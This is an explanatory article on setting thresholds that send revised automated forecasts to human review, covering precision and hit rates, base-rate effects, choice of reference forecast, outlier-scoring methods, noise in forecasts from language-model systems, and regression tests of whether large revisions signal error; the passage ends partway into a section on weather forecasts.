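# Setting thresholds that send changed forecasts to human review

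## Automated forecasts, review by exception and the two kinds of mistake

Review by exception is a way of checking forecasts that software produces in bulk. The software accepts most new forecasts without human review and sends a person only those that break a preset rule. A common rule tests how much a forecast has changed from its previous version.

Suppose a retailer regenerates 10,000 item forecasts every week. Last week's run forecast sales of 100 units for a kettle next month, and this week's run forecasts 130 for the same month. The older figure is the reference forecast, and the new figure minus the old one (+30 units, or 30%) is the revision. Because the revision exceeds the retailer's 25% threshold, the kettle is flagged, meaning it goes on a list for a planner to review. A toaster whose forecast rose from 100 to 104 stays off the list, and the retailer orders stock based on the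 new forecast. The 25% threshold comes from training material for Forecast Pro, a business forecasting package. Its example of an exception report lists the six items whose forecasts for the next month have changed by more than 25% since the last forecast for that month. A lower threshold would make the list longer.

### Manual, automatic and by exception

In Oracle's retail planning software, a forecast must be approved before other processes, such as replenishment (the routine reordering of stock), can use it, according to Oracle's *Forecast Approval Task*. Oracle's *Forecast Approval Exceptions* lists three approval methods. Under the manual method, a person approves the forecast values, amending them if necessary. Under the automatic method, the system approves its own forecast unchanged. Under the third, by exception, the system tests each forecast against rules the retailer has configured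 and leaves those that break a rule for a person to review, sorted by priority from urgent to informational. One available rule raises an alert when the forecasts from two consecutive weeks differ too much. The software also records which rule a forecast broke and whether a user or the overnight batch approved it, according to Oracle's *Forecast Review Task*. A retailer can mix the methods by changing the default for any single combination of product and location.

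A large product range has too many items for planners to handle most of them manually. Working through 10,000 forecasts at three minutes each takes 500 hours, so doing it every week would occupy twelve or thirteen people full time. Oracle describes its typical user as responsible for thousands of items at hundreds of stores, across many weeks at a time. Firms also can't easily hire enough analysts. Taylor and Letham (2017), drawing on their experience at Facebook, wrote in *Forecasting at Scale* that analysts who can produce good forecasts are rare and that demand for such forecasts often far outstrips supply. Their system also flags forecasts for an analyst, but on different grounds. It reruns the forecasting method from several past dates and picks out the series where the method did badly, for instance where it did worse than very simple baselines.

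The automatic method takes no reviewing time, but a bad number goes straight into an order. Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Forecast Critic*, a study from Amazon, that models with strong average results on past data still produce individual forecasts with obvious errors, and that corrupted input data or a deployment mistake can make a good model go wrong once it is live. In the purchasing systems they have in mind, which cover millions of products, nobody would see the number before the system acted on it.

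Review by exception therefore suits cases between two extremes, where there are many forecasts and a few days to review some of them. Thomas Olavson describes both extremes from his work at Google in *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting*. Forecasts that update at least daily leave no time for human review, so automation is the only choice. The other extreme is the forecast of how much data-centre capacity Google will need years from now. Because there is only one such forecast and a shortage would cost far more than empty floor space, people should review it thoroughly whether or not it has changed. Smaller operations can also have people review forecasts before release. *Automated Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2022) describes a pipeline that ran early on Monday morning, which left the team the whole day to discuss which locations to exclude. The paper recommends this arrangement over full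 automation but acknowledges that the effect of the human step has not yet been measured.

Review by exception is older than computers. In *Shop Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor pitied the manager "swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports" and proposed that an assistant read the summaries first and point out every departure from past averages or standards, both the especially good and the especially bad. He called this the exception principle, and it is now called management by exception. Statistical limits came in 1924, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs sketched the first control chart, which plots a measurement from a production process with a limit on either side of the average, typically three standard deviations away. Engineers treat points inside the limits as ordinary variation and look for a cause when a point falls outside. If the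 measurements follow a normal distribution, about 1 in 370 will fall outside three-standard-deviation limits by chance, so even a process with nothing wrong will occasionally raise an alarm. Retailers use a similar method in collaborative planning, forecasting and replenishment (CPFR), a scheme for sharing forecasts between shops and their suppliers that grew out of a 1995 initiative co-led by Wal-Mart. In NC State's guide, *CPFR Model*, the partners agree on exception criteria in advance, compare each item with them, look for the cause of any exception in a shared calendar of events, and submit a corrected forecast. For example, an item that a store has in stock 83% of the time is an exception if the criterion is 90%. The message format from VICS, the trade body behind CPFR, has a field for the threshold.

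### Faulty forecasts and unlucky ones

A planner reviewing the kettle forecast cannot know how many kettles the shop will sell. Because review happens before the outcome, it can only identify forecasts that are wrong given what could be known that day. Here, a forecast is faulty if a competent reviewer with only that information would have changed it, and sound otherwise.

Forecast error, the outcome minus the forecast, is separate from whether the forecast was faulty. A retailer might soundly forecast sales of 100 kettles and then sell 140 because a television cook praised that model. The error is 40, and no reviewer could have prevented it. The same retailer counts bottled water in cases of ten. If someone changes the sales feed so that it counts single bottles, the next forecast might be 1,000 cases when it should have been 100. That forecast would be faulty even if a heatwave pushed sales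 to 950 cases and the error was only −50.

Anyone who confuses a faulty forecast with a hard-to-forecast product will misjudge a review rule, because volatile products produce large errors however well the software works. Forecast Pro warns that users who monitor how badly a model fits past data often assume a large misfit means a poor model, and end up with a list of their most erratic products. Researchers face the same difficulty. In one experiment, Bhan and colleagues planted faults in artificial series, so they knew which forecasts were bad. They had no such labels for real sales data, so they relied on outcomes instead. They asked five large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to judge plots of 1,000 forecasts. The forecasts that a model flagged as unreasonable had a median error score between 17% and 74% higher than the rest, depending on the model. This is encouraging,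 but a model that had only learned to identify hard-to-forecast products would also show a gap.

The definition relies on judgement, and two competent reviewers will sometimes disagree. Forecast Pro describes a false positive as a flagged item whose forecast the reviewer decides to leave alone. Anyone can count these from a log, but the count assumes the reviewer is always right. It wrongly includes a good flag if a tired planner approves the forecast of 1,000 cases of water, and it misses a false alarm if a planner changes a sound forecast.

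### The four results

A forecast is either faulty or sound, and the rule either flags it or does not. All four combinations occur. The water is a correct flag, because its forecast jumped and was faulty. The kettle is a false alarm if its forecast rose by 30% because the retailer has booked a promotion. The planner will find the promotion and change nothing. The toaster is a correct pass. An example of a missed error is a garden chair that the retailer has decided to stop selling next week. Nobody has told the forecasting system, so the forecast is still 100. Because the revision is zero, no threshold on the size of revisions, however low, will flag the chair.

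Suppose that in a given week 200 of the retailer's 10,000 forecasts are faulty and that the 25% rule raises 650 flags, with the following results. (The counts are invented, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.)

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 correct flags | 490 false alarms | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 missed errors | 9,310 correct passes | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

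The hit rate is the share of faulty forecasts that the rule flags, which is 160 / 200 = 80% (first column). Precision is the share of flagged forecasts that are faulty, which is 160 / 650, or about 25% (first row). The retailer needs both numbers because either one alone is easy to raise. A rule that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%, and a rule that flags only the week's most implausible forecast may well have a precision of 100%.

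Overall accuracy, the share of all forecasts that a rule classifies correctly, is misleading here. The 25% rule classifies 9,470 of 10,000 forecasts correctly, while a rule that never flags anything classifies 9,800 correctly but catches no faults.

The retailer can estimate precision more easily than the hit rate. Its planners review the 650 flagged forecasts, so their log gives at least a rough precision. The hit rate also depends on the 40 missed errors, which are among the 9,350 forecasts that nobody opened. To estimate it, the retailer would also have to review a random selection of unflagged forecasts, called an audit sample.

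### Why most flags are false alarms when faults are rare

A precision of 25% looks like the mark of a poor rule. Yet this rule catches four faults in five and bothers the planners with only 5% of the sound forecasts (490 of 9,800). The trouble is that there are 49 sound forecasts for every faulty one, and 5% of a very large group outnumbers 80% of a small one. Keep the rule exactly as it is, with the same 80% and the same 5%, and vary only how many of the 10,000 forecasts are faulty:

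| Share of forecasts that are faulty | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 499 | 3% |

Statisticians know this as the base-rate effect. Write p for the share of forecasts that are faulty, h for the hit rate and f for the share of sound forecasts that the rule flags. Then

precision = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

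which for the retailer is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), the same 25% as before. In odds the workings are easier to see. Before the rule runs, the odds that a given forecast is faulty are 2 to 98. A flag multiplies those odds by h / f, which is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, and so brings them to 32 to 98, or roughly 1 to 3. The flag carries a lot of information. It just starts from very long odds. A pass carries information too: among the unflagged forecasts only 40 in 9,350 are faulty, about 0.4%, against 2% in the whole run.

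The formula also tells the retailer where an improvement would have to come from. If the rule caught every one of the 200 faults and still raised 490 false alarms, precision would creep up from 25% to 29%. To get to the point where half the flags are worth a planner's time, at the present hit rate, the retailer would have to bring the false alarms down from 490 to 160. With rare faults nearly all the room for better precision lies in how the rule treats sound forecasts. (Whether 25% is too low in the first place depends on what a review costs and what a missed error costs.)

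Published test scores need the same correction. For their main comparison, Bhan and colleagues used 500 artificial forecasts and spoiled half of them by shifting them up or down, altering the trend, stretching or squeezing the seasonal pattern, or adding spikes. The best of the five language models, all from 2025, scored 0.88 on F1, a measure that combines precision and hit rate and has a maximum of 1. A human expert scored 0.97 on the same plots. If each made mistakes at the same rate on faulty and sound forecasts, the model caught 88% of the faults and wrongly flagged 12% of the sound forecasts, while the expert caught 97% and wrongly flagged 3%. At those rates, in the retailer's week of 10,000 forecasts with 200 faults, the model would raise 176 correct flags and 1,176 false alarms, a precision of 13%. The expert would raise 194 correct flags and 294 false alarms, a precision of 40%. These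 rates come from faults that the experimenters deliberately made easy to see, by keeping only the worst three-quarters of the spoiled forecasts.

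## Choosing the reference forecast and measuring the change

Some of the retailer's 490 false alarms come from comparing the new forecast with an unsuitable older one, or from using a scale that makes trivial changes look large. Choosing a better reference forecast or scale can remove some of them without changing the 25% threshold.

### Which earlier forecast to compare with

The simplest reference is the last forecast the system generated. Comparing against it catches sudden changes between runs, such as those from a broken data feed, but the flag lasts only one run. Suppose the kettle's forecast goes from 100 to 130 while its planner is on holiday. The next week the system generates 131. The revision is now 1 unit, so the kettle drops off the review list although nobody has looked at it.

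If the reference is the last approved forecast, the kettle stays on the list because 131 is 31% above the approved 100. Oracle builds its "adjusted versus approved" alert this way, on the reasoning that one more week of sales data shouldn't usually change a forecast much. The drawback is that planners' amendments can cause flags. Suppose a planner raises the kettle from 100 to 140 for a promotion. The system's forecast doesn't account for the promotion and comes out at 101 the following week, a revision of −28%. That flag wastes time if the software will reapply the amendment anyway, but it is valuable if the amendment would otherwise have disappeared.

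A fixed baseline, such as the forecast behind the annual budget, also catches gradual movement that a moving reference misses. But by autumn, forecasts for much of the product range may have moved 25% from their January values for good reasons, and the review list fills up with items the planners have already dealt with. A retailer could compare forecasts with the fixed baseline once a quarter and with the last approved forecast every week.

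Past sales can also serve as a comparison, although the difference is then not a revision. Oracle offers alerts that compare the forecast with recent sales, last year's sales and the highest sales on record. These alerts help when the reference forecast already contains an error. Suppose a data feed starts counting bottled water in single bottles instead of cases, a planner approves the resulting forecast of 1,000 cases, and the system generates 1,000 again the next week. The revision is zero, and recent sales may not reveal the error because they come from the same feed. Last year's sales of about 100 cases would reveal it. Each of these alerts can also raise false alarms. Forecasts properly exceed recent sales when an item comes into season, and a change of business strategy can make last year a poor guide. A new product has no earlier forecast, so it needs a separate rule.

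### Comparing the same dates

Both forecasts must be for the same dates. This is easy to get wrong, because a system that forecasts four weeks ahead covers a different four weeks each time it runs. Here are two runs for an electric blanket before Christmas:

| | Week 47 | Week 48 | Week 49 | Week 50 | Week 51 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in week 46 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 48 | – | 120 |
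| Made in week 47 | – | 22 | 31 | 49 | 60 | 162 |

The totals differ by 35%, enough to trigger a flag, mostly because the second total includes a busy week in place of a quiet one. Over weeks 48 to 50, which both runs cover, the forecast rose from 100 to 102.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring forecast stability, uses the term vertical stability for agreement between forecasts made at different times for the same date. Horizontal stability describes how the forecast varies across dates within a single run. The blanket's climb from 22 to 60 is horizontal movement that reflects Christmas demand. A review rule should respond only to vertical movement.

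Oracle totals the new forecast and the last approved one, stopping one period before the new forecast ends because the approved one goes no further. With weekly runs, this is right if someone approved the item last week. If the last approval is three weeks old, the approved forecast doesn't cover the new forecast's final three weeks, so all three must be left out.

Adding up the weeks also hides changes in timing. If the retailer moves a promotion from week 49 to week 50, the total may stay the same while both weeks change by half. *Alert Thresholds Task*, a chapter in Oracle's guide to its demand forecasting software, describes two versions of the same alert, partly for this reason. The overnight version tests one total for each product and store, while the version in the planner's workbook tests every period separately so that the planner can go straight to the week that changed. A length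 setting limits the comparison to the nearest weeks, because a user with a 52-week forecast may not care about changes near the end of it.

### Percentages and small numbers

The 25% rule flags a forecast that rises from 2 units to 3, because that is a 50% increase. It accepts a rise from 10,000 units to 11,500, which adds 1,500 units but is only a 15% increase. Retailers that forecast every product in every store have many items with forecasts as small as the first.

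The usual remedy is to add a threshold for sales volume. In Oracle's example, the alert applies only to items that sell at least one unit a week and whose forecast differs from the approved one by more than 10%. The guide explains that planners would otherwise be overwhelmed by alerts for low sellers. A retailer can set default values and override them for a particular product and store.

A volume cut-off is crude because, if the software calculates the rate of sales from past sales, an item that sells one unit a fortnight will not be reviewed even when a fault raises its forecast to 900. Using several volume bands, each with its own threshold, is less crude. For a separate alert that compares recent forecasts with actual sales, Oracle suggests tolerating an error of 10,000% on items that sell less than one unit a week, 100% on those that sell between one and ten, and 40% on those that sell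 more. The same approach would work for revisions, with different numbers.

### Weighing a ratio by size

Official statistics has a smoother solution. Statistical offices ask the same businesses for the same figures every month or quarter, and have to decide which changes to query. In 1986 Hidiroglou and Berthelot published a method that lets the importance of a ratio grow gradually with the size of the numbers behind it. R Documentation's *Hidiroglou-Berthelot procedure for detecting outliers with periodic data*, which accompanies an implementation in the programming language R, sets out the formula. Applied to forecasts, it starts with the ratio r of each new forecast to its reference, and the median m of those ratios over all items. Then

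s = r/m − 1 if r is at least m, and s = 1 − m/r if r is below m

E = s × (the larger of the two forecasts)^U

The first line makes rises and falls comparable. In percentages a forecast that doubles has gone up by 100% and one that halves has gone down by only 50%; with m = 1 their s values are +1 and −1. The second line brings in size. U lies between 0, where size makes no difference, and 1, where it counts in full. Common choices are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the typical forecast hasn't moved (m = 1), the scores look like this:

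| Item | Reference | New | Change | E with U = 0 | E with U = 0.5 | E with U = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow seller | 2 | 3 | +50% | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| Toaster | 100 | 104 | +4% | 0.04 | 0.41 | 4.2 |
| Kettle | 100 | 130 | +30% | 0.30 | 3.4 | 39 |
| Best seller | 10,000 | 11,500 | +15% | 0.15 | 16 | 1,725 |
| Bottled water | 100 | 1,000 | +900% | 9.0 | 285 | 9,000 |

The slow seller outranks the kettle and the best seller at U = 0 but falls behind both at U = 0.5, where the water is far ahead of everything else.

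The lower limit is the median score minus C times the distance from the median to the lower quartile, and the upper limit is the median plus C times the distance to the upper quartile. C is commonly 4 or 7, though some data need 40 or more. If the retailer's scores had a median of 0 and quartiles of −0.6 and 0.7, C = 4 would give limits of −2.4 and 2.8. With those limits, the kettle, the best seller and the water would go to a planner.

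This method may work less well on forecasts than on survey data because many slow sellers have exactly the same forecast two weeks running. If half of all items are unchanged and the rest split evenly between rises and falls, both quartiles equal the median, and the limits become so narrow that nearly every item that changed is flagged. To prevent this, the formula sets a minimum distance of A times the median score, with A usually 0.05, but the median score is close to zero by construction, so the minimum has little effect. R Documentation reports that Hidiroglou and Emond (2018) later suggested using the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of the quartiles. With an even split between rises and falls, this prevents the problem until about four-fifths of the items are unchanged.

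The method also discards any pair that contains a zero. A planner ought to see a forecast that drops from 100 to zero, so such drops need a separate check. Because the scores are relative to the median ratio, a fault that raises every forecast by 20% leaves every score at zero. The retailer should therefore monitor m as well.

### Dividing by the usual revision

If two products both average 100 sales a month, but one sells steadily and the other depends on the weather, a 30-unit revision is probably more unusual for the steady one. A standardised revision accounts for this by dividing the revision by the usual size of revisions for that kind of item at that forecast horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it is for).

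Take the kettle. Its last eleven weekly revisions at this horizon, in units and sorted by size, were

−9, −6, −5, −4, −2, 0, +1, +3, +5, +8, +60

The 60 was a data fault last spring. The standard deviation of the eleven is 19, and dividing the new revision of +30 by it gives 1.6, which looks unremarkable. But that one fault accounts for most of the 19. A robust estimate, meaning one that a few extreme values can't distort much, gives a different answer:

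1. The median revision is 0, so the distances from the median are the revisions without their signs: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 60.
2. The middle distance is 5. Statisticians call this the median absolute deviation.
3. Multiplying by 1.4826 puts it on the same footing as a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed: 5 × 1.4826 = 7.4.
4. The standardised revision is 30 / 7.4 = 4.1.

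The kettle's forecast has therefore changed by about four times its usual revision. For an umbrella with a usual revision of 25 units, the same +30 would give 1.2, so a threshold of 3 would not send it to review. Products with seasonal volume need percentage revisions or logarithms of ratios in step 1, because a revision in units that is normal for sun cream in July would be enormous in January.

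The horizon matters because distant forecasts tend to change more. In *Forecast Inconsistencies*, Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson compared weather forecasts made 12 hours apart for the same moment, using two and a half years of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the forecast values across the region, so that they could compare forecasts with different variability. The average change still grew with the horizon in both systems. A retailer that used one figure for the usual revision at all horizons would flag too many forecasts for distant months and too few for next week.

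Zsótér and colleagues counted a change as a jump if it exceeded half the average change, with the average taken as a root mean square. That suits their purpose, which was to count how often forecasts zigzag. In February 2008, for example, successive forecasts for the 23rd showed a ridge of high pressure over Britain, then a much more westerly flow, then the ridge again. As a review threshold it would be hopeless: if changes follow a normal distribution, about 62% of them exceed half their root mean square. (Whether a jumpy forecast is also a bad one is a separate question.)

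Standardising creates three problems. If an item's forecast hardly ever moves, its usual revision is near zero, and a change of one unit produces a huge standardised value, so the denominator needs a minimum. Eleven revisions give only a rough estimate of the usual revision, and new items have no revisions, so it makes sense to pool similar items. If a product's data feed breaks every other week, its usual revision will be large even with a robust estimate, so the faults the retailer wants to find will produce ordinary standardised values.

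### When the forecast is a probability

Some forecasts are probabilities, such as the chance that a shop will run out of kettles before the next delivery. Suppose that chance rises from 2% to 6% in one shop and from 50% to 54% in another. Both have risen by four percentage points, but the risk has tripled in the first shop and grown by only 8% in the second.

Log-odds capture the difference. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

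from 2% to 6%: ln(0.06/0.94) − ln(0.02/0.98) = −2.75 + 3.89 = 1.14

from 50% to 54%: ln(0.54/0.46) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.16 − 0 = 0.16

Log-odds suit this measurement because, under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds. The multiplier is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event will not. Evidence that justifies going from 2% to 6% must have a multiplier of about 3.1, while going from 50% to 54% takes only 1.2. The change in log-odds therefore measures how much evidence the system would need to justify its revision.

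Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built a forecasting system that records its work in this form. A language model derives a starting probability from a quantitative model. It then lists developments that the quantitative model leaves out and gives each one an odds multiplier, and the software multiplies them together. A reviewer of a flagged forecast from such a system can see which multiplier is new and check the evidence for it.

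Log-odds exaggerate changes near 0% and 100%, much as percentages do for small quantities. A fall from 0.1% to 0.01% is a revision of 2.3 in log-odds, twice the size of the one from 2% to 6%, but few retailers would care about it. Percentage points better reflect the money at stake. If running out costs £1,000, a four-point change alters the expected loss by £40 at either shop. A rule can require a minimum change on both scales, just as Oracle's requires both a relative difference and a volume.

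### Comparing whole distributions

A forecast may also consist of a range of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. Suppose last week's run gave the kettle an even chance of selling 90 or 110, and this week's gives it an even chance of 60 or 140. The average is still 100, so the ordinary revision is zero, yet the retailer now needs far more spare stock to be safe. Ma and colleagues point out that measures based on single numbers miss this kind of instability. They use a squared distance between the old distribution F and the new one G:

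d² = E|X − Y| − ½·E|X − X′| − ½·E|Y − Y′|

Here E means the average, X and X′ are independent draws from F, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from G. The first term is the average gap between an old outcome and a new one. The other two terms subtract the spread within each forecast. For the kettle, the gaps between old and new outcomes are 30, 50, 50 and 30, which average 40. Two draws from the old forecast differ by 10 on average and two from the new one by 40, so d² = 40 − 5 − 20 = 15. If the forecast had instead moved up by 30 without widening, to an even chance of 120 or 140, d² would be 20, so by this measure the widening is nearly as large a change as that rise.

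If both forecasts are single numbers, the last two terms are zero and d² is the size of the revision. If the actual outcome replaces one of the forecasts, the formula becomes the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure of accuracy for forecasts of this type. Weather centres can apply the formula directly to an ensemble, a set of model runs from slightly different starting conditions, by averaging over all pairs of runs.

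An alternative that takes less computation is to compare only a few quantiles, the levels that sales have a given chance of staying below. Ma and colleagues object that this overlooks changes between and beyond the chosen levels. But for a retailer that always orders up to the 95th percentile, a change in that percentile may be all that matters.

### How much the forecast moves when nothing has changed

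Before interpreting a revision, the retailer needs to know how much its forecasts change when the inputs stay the same. To find this noise floor, it reruns the system on the same inputs and measures the differences. Many statistical methods give the same answer every time, but forecasters built on large language models don't, because their words are sampled partly at random.

Published Brier scores give an idea of the size of this noise. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Averaging ten runs should lower the expected score by nine-tenths of the variance between runs, compared with a single run, whatever the outcomes are. In *AIA Forecaster*, a 2025 report by Alur, Stadie and colleagues from the investment firm Bridgewater, one run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. That implies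 a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between runs on the same question. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of a forecaster using GPT-5.1 and web search improved the score from 0.1517 to 0.1417, which implies a standard deviation of more than 10 points. Both estimates are rough, and a few very unstable questions can raise them a lot. Alur and colleagues attribute the instability to the randomness of the models and to runs that miss a key piece of information or rely too much on a wrong base rate.

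A revision contains the noise of two runs, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single run. With a standard deviation of 7 points per run, a revision's is about 10 points. If the noise is roughly normal and similar across questions, a rule that flags changes of more than 10 points would flag about 30% of forecasts in a week without any news.

Repeated forecasts from the same input can vary enough to matter even when a stability statistic looks good. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a model 6,075 different survey responses and asked for three forecasts from each without changing the input. Differences between responses accounted for about 96% of the variance in the forecasts. The remaining 4% corresponds to a standard deviation one-fifth that of all the forecasts together. Variation of that size could be larger than most weekly revisions, which are much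 smaller than the differences between products. Yes-or-no answers can also change between runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), where models judged whether financial returns were predictable, two runs of the same model on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on which of three models was used.

Averaging several runs divides the noise by the square root of the number of runs. With five runs, the noise in a forecast drops from 7 points to 3.1, and the noise in a revision drops from about 10 to 4.4. The 10-point rule would then flag about 2% of unchanged forecasts instead of 30%. The reference has to be an average too, because comparing a single old run with the average of five new ones still leaves 7.7 points of noise in the revision. Alur and colleagues found that most of the gain in accuracy came with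 the first five runs, and that the median worked as well as the mean.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) is more sceptical of averaging, because runs of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If their correlation is 0.9, ten runs are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones. This is a good reason not to expect much extra accuracy, but averaging still lowers the noise floor, because the differences between runs average out however large the shared error is. The retailer gets steadier forecasts, though they may still be consistently wrong.

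The rerun has to repeat every step that varies in normal use. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that takes the median of five forecasts, but all five start from the same research notes, so their spread leaves out any variation in the research. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that a model's answers may shift over time even with the same version and prompt. If they do, five reruns within an hour would understate the noise between one Monday and the next. Saving the inputs and repeating the run on several days avoids this problem.

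Running every forecast five times would mean 50,000 runs a week for the retailer. It could instead run only the 650 flagged items four more times, which adds 2,600 runs, and drop those whose revision shrinks below the threshold. This removes false alarms caused by noise in the new run, but not those caused by noise in a single-run reference. It also doesn't catch real changes that noise cancelled out.

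## Whether a large change is a sign of error

A threshold on revisions helps only if faulty forecasts tend to have larger revisions than sound ones. The retailer's 25% rule flags 650 forecasts, of which 160 are faulty. If faults were unrelated to revision size, about 13 of the 650 would be faulty, the same as in a random sample of that size.

A large change in a forecast may not be a sign of error, because forecasts should change when new information arrives. If a promotion is cancelled, a system whose forecast changes sharply is better than one that ignores the cancellation. The retailer therefore has to work out how much of the movement in its forecasts comes from new information and how much comes from errors.

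### A revision measures the old forecast's error

Suppose last week's kettle forecast was 100, this week's is 130, and the shop goes on to sell 135. The old error is 35 and the new error is 5. The difference between them is the revision, and this holds whatever the numbers are:

old error = new error + revision

Now suppose the new forecast makes full use of the information available when the system produced it, including the old forecast. Its error then can't be correlated with the revision. If sales usually fell short of forecasts that had just gone up, the system could have learned this from its records and raised those forecasts by less. With no correlation, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) simply add:

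variance of old error = variance of new error + variance of revision

If revisions have a standard deviation of 8 units and the new forecasts' errors have a standard deviation of 20, the old forecasts' errors have a variance of 400 + 64 = 464 and a standard deviation of 21.5.

So in this ideal case, a large revision shows that the old forecast was wrong. When a forecast rises by 30, the old one was too low by 30 on average, while the expected error of the new one is still zero. A planner who has already ordered 100 kettles should review that order, but she has no reason yet to distrust the new forecast of 130.

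### What faults do to the relationship

Real systems also make mistakes. Suppose the new forecast contains fault noise, meaning random errors unrelated to the news or the eventual outcome. The news still has a standard deviation of 8 units, and the fault noise has a standard deviation of 4 units.

1. The revision is now news plus fault, so its variance is 64 + 16 = 80.
2. A fault that raises the forecast by 4 units lowers the error by 4. The covariance between the new error and the revision is therefore −16.
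3. The slope of a regression of new error on revision is the covariance divided by the variance of the revision: −16 / 80 = −0.2.

In general,

slope = − fault variance / (news variance + fault variance)

A slope of 0 means that revisions reflect only new information, and a slope of −1 means that they are entirely error. At a slope of −0.2, a forecast that has risen by 30 is too high by 6 on average, so if the kettle's forecast has risen from 100 to 130, the best guess is 124.

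That suggests a remedy with no reviewers in it: shrink every revision by a fifth. If the fault noise really consists of small mistakes in every forecast, shrinking is the better remedy, because a planner who opens the kettle's forecast will not find anything in particular to correct. Review makes sense when a few forecasts have big faults and the rest have none. The slope can't tell these situations apart. Suppose 1% of forecasts have faults with a standard deviation of 40 units and the other 99% are clean. The fault variance is still 0.01 × 1,600 = 16, and the slope is still −0.2. But if both news and faults follow normal distributions, the chance that a forecast is faulty now depends heavily on its revision:

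| Size of revision | Chance that the forecast is faulty |
|---|---|
| 15 units | 1% |
| 20 units | 4% |
| 25 units | 18% |
| 30 units | 63% |
| 40 units | over 99% |

A threshold works very well here. It would work less well in a real shop, where promotions and heatwaves cause more 30-unit revisions than a normal distribution would imply. Because these revisions respond to real news, a large revision is weaker evidence of a fault.

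### Running the test

To estimate the slope, the retailer collects past forecasts with their revisions, waits for the sales figures and fits

new error = a + b × revision

A test of whether large changes signal error should use the forecasts as the system generated them, because the amended versions no longer contain the errors that planners fixed. Sales records can also hide part of the error, because when a forecast is too low and the shop sells out, recorded sales can't exceed the stock.

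The test needs a lot of data because most of the error comes from things nobody could foresee. With new errors of about 20 units, a slope of −0.2 corresponds to a correlation of only −0.09. Detecting that with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 1,000 independent forecasts. The retailer produces 10,000 a week, but they aren't independent, since one hot weekend affects hundreds of items. Economists often have few forecasts of each event, and in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, Clements (1997) looked at pooling forecasts of different events to make tests of this kind more powerful. A retailer can pool many weeks and items if it treats each week as a cluster when it calculates the uncertainty.

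A negative slope doesn't prove that there are faults, because a model that puts too much weight on last week's sales will also overshoot. In that case, the model needs to be changed. A sluggish model gives a positive slope, because sales move further in the direction of the revision than the forecast did. If a sluggish system also has faulty data, the two effects can cancel and give a slope of zero.

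The slope also depends on errors in the old forecast. If both forecasts contain independent fault noise with a standard deviation of 4, the variance of the revision rises to 96 and the slope weakens to −0.17. If only the old forecast was faulty, the slope is zero however large the revisions are, because they correct earlier errors.

The arithmetic can be checked by comparing the variance of the revisions with the fall in error variance from the old forecast to the new. The two are equal when the forecasts are sound, but the variance of the revisions is larger when the new forecast contains fault noise. In the example with a clean old forecast, error variance falls by 48, from 464 to 416, while the revisions have a variance of 80. The fault variance is half the difference of 32, or 16. This check contains the same information as the slope, but it may be easier to explain to a manager that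 the forecasts are moving more than their improvement in accuracy can justify.

### Testing the size of the error instead

The first regression looks for overshooting. It can miss a system that overshoots on half its items and undershoots on the other half, because the two slopes cancel. A second regression ignores direction:

size of new error = c + d × size of revision

If d is positive, larger revisions come with larger errors of either sign, which is closer to what a review rule assumes. But d can be positive even if every forecast is sound. A regression that combines umbrellas and salt will give a positive d because umbrellas have both larger revisions and larger errors. The retailer should first standardise revisions and errors, or test similar items separately.

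News can also raise or lower d. An unexpected craze for a toy raises the forecast and makes it less certain, while a decision to stop selling the toy cuts the forecast to zero and makes it almost certain.

This regression is poor at detecting small faults. If news, faults and unforeseeable error are normally distributed with standard deviations of 8, 4 and 20 units, the new forecast's average absolute error is 16.2 units when the forecast hasn't changed and 16.9 when it has changed by 30. Few retailers would notice that difference in their records.

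### Why rare gross faults can escape both regressions

Suppose one forecast in 5,000 is ten times too high, like the 1,000 cases of bottled water. The retailer would get about two of these a week, enough to fill a warehouse. Yet a random sample of 1,000 past forecasts has an 82% chance of containing none of them, in which case neither regression would show that the system makes gross errors.

A single large fault can greatly change the slope fitted to a sample. If 1,000 forecasts have a slope of −0.2, adding one fault of 900 units moves it to about −0.93. An analyst who notices this will probably remove the point as an outlier or switch to a method that limits the influence of extreme values, which returns the slope to −0.2. That slope describes the ordinary forecasts fairly well but leaves out the fault. The retailer should report the slope with and without the extreme points, and have someone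 examine each of the forecasts behind them.

A slope near zero shows that ordinary revisions mostly reflect new information. A threshold aimed at gross faults can still be worth keeping.

### Evidence from weather forecasts

Weather centres produce a new forecast for the same moment every few hours and learn the outcome within days, so researchers can use long records to test whether large changes are a sign of error. Forecasters have a rule of thumb that if successive forecasts for the same day show a trend, the trend will probably continue. They may also take agreement between successive forecasts as a sign that the latest one is accurate.

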